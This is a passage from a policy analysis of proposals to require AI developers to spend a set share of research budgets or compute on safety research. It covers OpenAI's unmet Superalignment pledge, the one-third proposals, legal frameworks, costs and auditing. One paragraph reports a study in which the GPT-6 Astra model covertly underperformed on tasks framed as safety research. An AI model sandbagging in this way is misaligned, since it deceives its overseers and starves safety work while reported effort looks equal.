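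In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI disbanded the team. About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but the sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

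Two people made similar complaints under their own names. Leike wrote after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, testified to the US Senate that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

That summer, a group of senators asked OpenAI in a letter, published by Senator Schatz's office, whether it would honor the 20% commitment and, if not, what percentage of its computing went to safety research. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would devote 20% of its computing to safety-related research over several years, as promised, NDTV (2024) reported. He added that OpenAI had always intended the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not only one team.

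The original announcement partly supports him, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But the pledge was for superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on current models, misuse and bias. If all safety research counts, projects OpenAI was already running could help it reach the 20%. The invented developer raised its safety share in the same way, by widening the definition.

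Kahn's sources provide strong evidence that the Superalignment team did not receive 20% while it existed, but they do not settle whether OpenAI as a whole will supply the promised computing by July 2027, when the four years end. To check that, an outsider would need to know how much computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which projects it counts towards the pledge, and how much each one used.

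The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives a separate 20% figure that could add to the confusion. This figure is for the compute used to monitor the company's models. Monitoring is a mitigation measure, so that compute should not count towards a research pledge.

### Spending and results

Even a fully documented 20% would measure only what went into the research. A developer can put a lot of resources into research without finding anything useful, and a small study can expose a flaw that affects every large model. An outsider should therefore also read some of the research and check whether the developer changed a model or a safeguard because of it.

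Spending may become a weaker guide to results as AI models do more of the research. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. A developer that gave such a model equal computing for both kinds of work could truthfully report an even split, yet get much less safety research done.

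## What a binding research-spending share would require

The proposal that developers spend a third of their research budgets on safety dates from October 2023, the same month as the Code. On 24 October, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, asked large technology firms and public funding bodies to devote "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to a list of research problems and to "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". According to Insurance Journal (2023), the authors included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and a Nobel laureate. *Science* published the paper in May 2024.

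The main reason Bengio and colleagues gave was that safety research is neglected. By the estimates they cite, only 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety. They argue that training bigger models with more computing power makes them more capable but does not solve problems such as dishonest output or opaque reasoning. Those problems need dedicated research, they say, and more of it may bring progress because little has been done. They also say they do not know whether technical work can solve the problems in time.

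The paper gives no calculation for the one-third figure. It calls the amount "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", meaning work that makes models more powerful. But if a budget contains only safety and capabilities work, a third for safety leaves twice as much for capabilities.

Bengio and colleagues did not ask governments to make this share compulsory. They wanted regulators to mandate other measures, including whistleblower protection, incident reporting, registration of advanced models and access for outside auditors. Developers would also have to present safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits. They would be liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented. Bengio and colleagues expected liability and safety cases to give companies a reason to invest in safety.

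### Later proposals

The same fraction appeared a week later in a statement from the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, a meeting of scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. The statement, published in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), calls for leading developers to make "a minimum spending commitment of one third" of their AI research and development, and for governments to fund academic and nonprofit research in at least the same proportion. The developers would make this commitment themselves rather than have it imposed by a rule. The third Dialogue met in Venice in September 2024. The summary of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) highlights emergency preparedness, a framework for assuring safety and research on independent verification.

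By 2026, the proposals were for shares of computing power instead of budgets, and one would make the share a legal duty. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed that the US government require frontier companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for published safety research. The minimum would start at about 5% and could rise to about 25%. At 25%, another 70% would serve outside customers and 5% would be left for capabilities research, so the plan is mainly a way to slow AI development.

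*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting capabilities research directly. In the paper's example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's computing to 19%. Other research, which includes safety, rises only from 4% to 11%, because most of the freed computing goes to serving customers. A cap on capabilities research therefore does not guarantee much more safety research.

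The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, prefers incentives. It proposes that once automated AI research passes a risk threshold, policy should encourage companies to move computing and staff either to applications or to making that research safer. Under this proposal, a company could choose applications and add nothing to safety research.

An online forum post by ptd (2026), *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, asks companies to devote 25% of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on an index of AI capabilities. The post puts GPT-6 Astra at 169. ptd bases the percentage on nuclear plants, where safety protocols and procedures often account for at least 20% to 30% of capital costs. But those are mitigation measures, so the comparison is little guide to how much to spend on research.

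| Proposal | Minimum for safety | Share of what | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, October 2023 | One third | AI research and development budget | Appeal |
| First International Dialogue, October 2023 | One third | AI research and development | Appeal |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | 5%, rising to 25% | All computing | Proposed legal duty |
| IFP, 2026 | No figure | Not applicable | Proposed incentive |
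| Larsen and Dean, November 2026 | None, but a cap on capabilities research | All computing | Proposed cap with audited disclosure |
| ptd, November 2026 | 25% | Computing | Appeal, with government pressure as a fallback |

None of these is a funding condition, which would limit public grants or contracts to developers that meet a minimum research-spending share. IFP's incentive could take that form.

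### What existing laws require

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Japan's 2025 AI law do not require companies to spend a set share of their research budgets on safety. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The California Assembly described the bill in an official analysis as a "light-touch approach" based on transparency. The RAISE Act has similar aims. Japan's law promotes AI research and use, and relies on companies' cooperation instead of fines.

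The draft Great American AI Act, a federal bill from June 2026, follows the same pattern. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* lists the bill's duties as publishing a risk framework, issuing safety reports before releases and reporting accidents. In September, six AI and chip companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for independent auditors and oversight by company boards. According to Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the accord sets no amount of computing for safety research.

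A spending rule would also go against the recent trend in American legislation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

The EU comes closest to a rule on resources. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from such models. The EU's Code of Practice, which is separate from the G7's Code, offers a voluntary way to comply. Measure 8.2 of its *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in an online copy from the Future of Life Institute, calls for managers to oversee resources for the people who handle these risks. The resources must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models" and include staff, money, information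 and computing.

| | Action 8 and HAIP reporting | EU AI Act and Measure 8.2 |
|---|---|---|
| What receives resources | Research and mitigation measures | People responsible for managing systemic risks |
| How much | Developers should "prioritize" it | Whatever is "appropriate" for the risks |
| Who receives the evidence | The public, through filings | The EU's AI Office, with public summaries where necessary |
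| Possible consequence | Removal from the HAIP list, for example for inaccurate information | Requests for information, access to models or recalls under the AI Act |

The European Commission was due to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following the EU's Code of Practice does not conclusively prove compliance with the AI Act.

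A developer can meet a spending percentage without meeting a duty to provide adequate resources, and vice versa. Suppose a developer spends a third of its research budget on safety, but the team that tests for biological weapons risks cannot get enough computing power to finish before a release. The developer meets a one-third rule but probably falls short of Measure 8.2. Another developer might fully equip its risk managers with 3% of its budget and do no long-term safety research. It could satisfy Measure 8.2 but miss the one-third target.

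### What one third would cost

The invented developer in the worked example spends $290 million of its $10 billion research and development budget on safety research. If the total stays the same, a one-third share would be $3.33 billion, about 11.5 times as much. Its other research and development spending would have to fall from $9.71 billion to $6.67 billion, a cut of 31%.

The developer could instead keep spending $9.71 billion on its other work, but it would then have to raise safety research to half that amount, or about $4.86 billion. This is nearly 17 times the current level and would bring the total budget to about $14.57 billion. A law that states only the percentage lets the developer choose either route.

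### Choices for a drafter

A law first needs a threshold to determine which developers it covers. California's legislature raised SB 53's revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly. The EU presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter expected it to cover 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. A revenue threshold instead misses a rich laboratory that sells nothing. A drafter could avoid both problems by basing the threshold on AI research spending, which each company would have to calculate anyway.

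The definition of safety research matters as much as the percentage. Bengio and colleagues include bias and society's defences against misuse, so their one-third share is easier to reach than a third for alignment and interpretability alone. Mitigation measures need a separate budget line. In Larsen and Dean's example, safeguard classifiers, which filter for dangerous use, take 4% of computing before any reallocation, and research outside capabilities takes another 4%. Counting both as safety research would double the reported share from 4% to 8% with no additional research.

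A drafter could define the total by borrowing from Dean W. Ball's draft statute, which ties AI research and development spending to American accounting rules. The percentage depends heavily on which total is used. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, safety research would take 25% of all computing, but 83% of the computing left after serving customers.

Leaving computing out of the calculation would make the rule much weaker. If the law counted only staff, the hypothetical developer could move more people to safety research without giving them the chips to run large experiments.

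Counting computing toward a required share would take better records than developers now keep. According to Gan, Anthropic estimated from one week of best-effort labels that about 6% of its research computing went to safety. The company manages its computing as one pool and does not assess it by workload. If the estimate is right, Anthropic would need about 5.5 times as much safety computing to reach a third of the same total.

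Auditors would therefore need access to internal records. The AI Futures Project proposes giving outside auditors extensive access to each company, while California's legislature dropped a requirement for independent audits from SB 53. Dean and Larsen propose logging and checking every workload, and estimate that robust auditing could limit error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points, auditors could easily tell a 4% share from a 33% share, but not from an 8% share. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that audited disclosure should come first. That order makes sense for a binding share too, because regulators would need to be able to measure the percentage before they could enforce it.

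A law could also let companies pay outsiders to do the research. The AI Futures Project would allow them to donate computing power to safety nonprofits. This would make it harder for a company to pass off its own product work as safety research, but outside researchers may lack access to its newest models. The law could require companies to provide that access along with the money or computing power.

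The penalty has to be large enough to deter developers from breaking the rule. One federal bill described by the law firm King & Spalding would fine companies at least $100,000 a day for denying the government access to a model for testing. At the minimum rate, that is $36.5 million a year. The invented developer would save $3.04 billion a year by ignoring a one-third rule, so paying the fine would be more profitable than complying. Requiring it to pay the whole shortfall into a research fund, plus a surcharge, would remove that incentive.

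Finally, a drafter must decide whether the share should change over time. Gan models a developer that initially uses 5% of its computing for safety, and assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe during 18 months of rapid progress. Raising the safety share to a constant 14.8%, by diverting computing from customers, lowers that chance to 57.7%. Using 25.8% early and 5% later takes the same amount of computing from customers but lowers the chance to 52.1%, because early knowledge reduces all the later risks.

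These probabilities depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts, but the result conflicts with the AI Futures Project's plan to start with a low minimum. The project would start low to learn how to enforce the rule before raising the minimum. Governments could reconcile the two by testing a low minimum now and raising it before the most dangerous period begins.

### Objections and replies

Relabelling is the most serious practical problem. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and doubts that regulators could separate the two. Under the widest definition in the worked example, the developer already spends $3.19 billion on safety and would need only $143 million more to reach one third, instead of $3.04 billion.

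The project would address this by requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from any computing they count towards the minimum. A company that used this computing to improve its products would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. The project acknowledges that companies may keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them. It would allow some redactions, but auditors would check that companies still publish any advances in capabilities.

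A sudden increase could also require more safety researchers than are available. If the invented developer gave safety a third of both its staff and its computing, it would need 833 safety researchers instead of 200, and $2.5 billion of computing instead of $150 million. Hiring or retraining that many people would take time, and extra computing cannot fully replace them. Under the assumptions of Gan's main model, nearly tripling the safety share of computing speeds up the growth of safety knowledge by only about 36%. These limits are a good reason to phase in the larger share, though only a weak reason to stay at 3%.

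Safety research can also make models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that devoting 25% of computing to safety would advance capabilities as much as devoting another 5% directly to capabilities research. In its plan, that would double the effective amount of capabilities research. This is a serious problem for a law meant to slow AI development, but a much smaller one for a law meant to produce more knowledge about safety. Gan finds that a fixed share performs almost as well as one chosen with full knowledge of how safety research works, unless that research also advances capabilities. In that case, a regulator could have required a higher share.

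Companies may object that they would fall behind competitors. A binding share addresses this better than an appeal for voluntary spending because it applies to every domestic rival, but foreign developers could still spend less. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at roughly four to eight months, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped altogether. A one-third rule is much milder than a halt. In Gan's main model, the speed of capabilities research depends on the square root of the computing it uses, so a 31% cut in that computing would slow it by about 17%. That slowdown would still matter, especially to a developer with only a small lead.

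The most basic disagreement is over whether the law should regulate spending at all. Stuart Russell, who signed the 2023 Dialogue statement and co-wrote the one-third paper, said that developers who cannot show their approach is safe "cannot build or deploy their systems". A company that could meet this standard for less would have no reason to spend a third of its budget, and spending that much should not excuse a company that fails to meet it.

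The AI Futures Project also considers limits on risk the ideal form of regulation, but warns that companies would press assessors for favourable judgments and that rules focused on near-term risk might not encourage long-term research. A spending share is easier to check and could support work that produces results only years later. It is therefore more useful as an addition to safety requirements than as a replacement.
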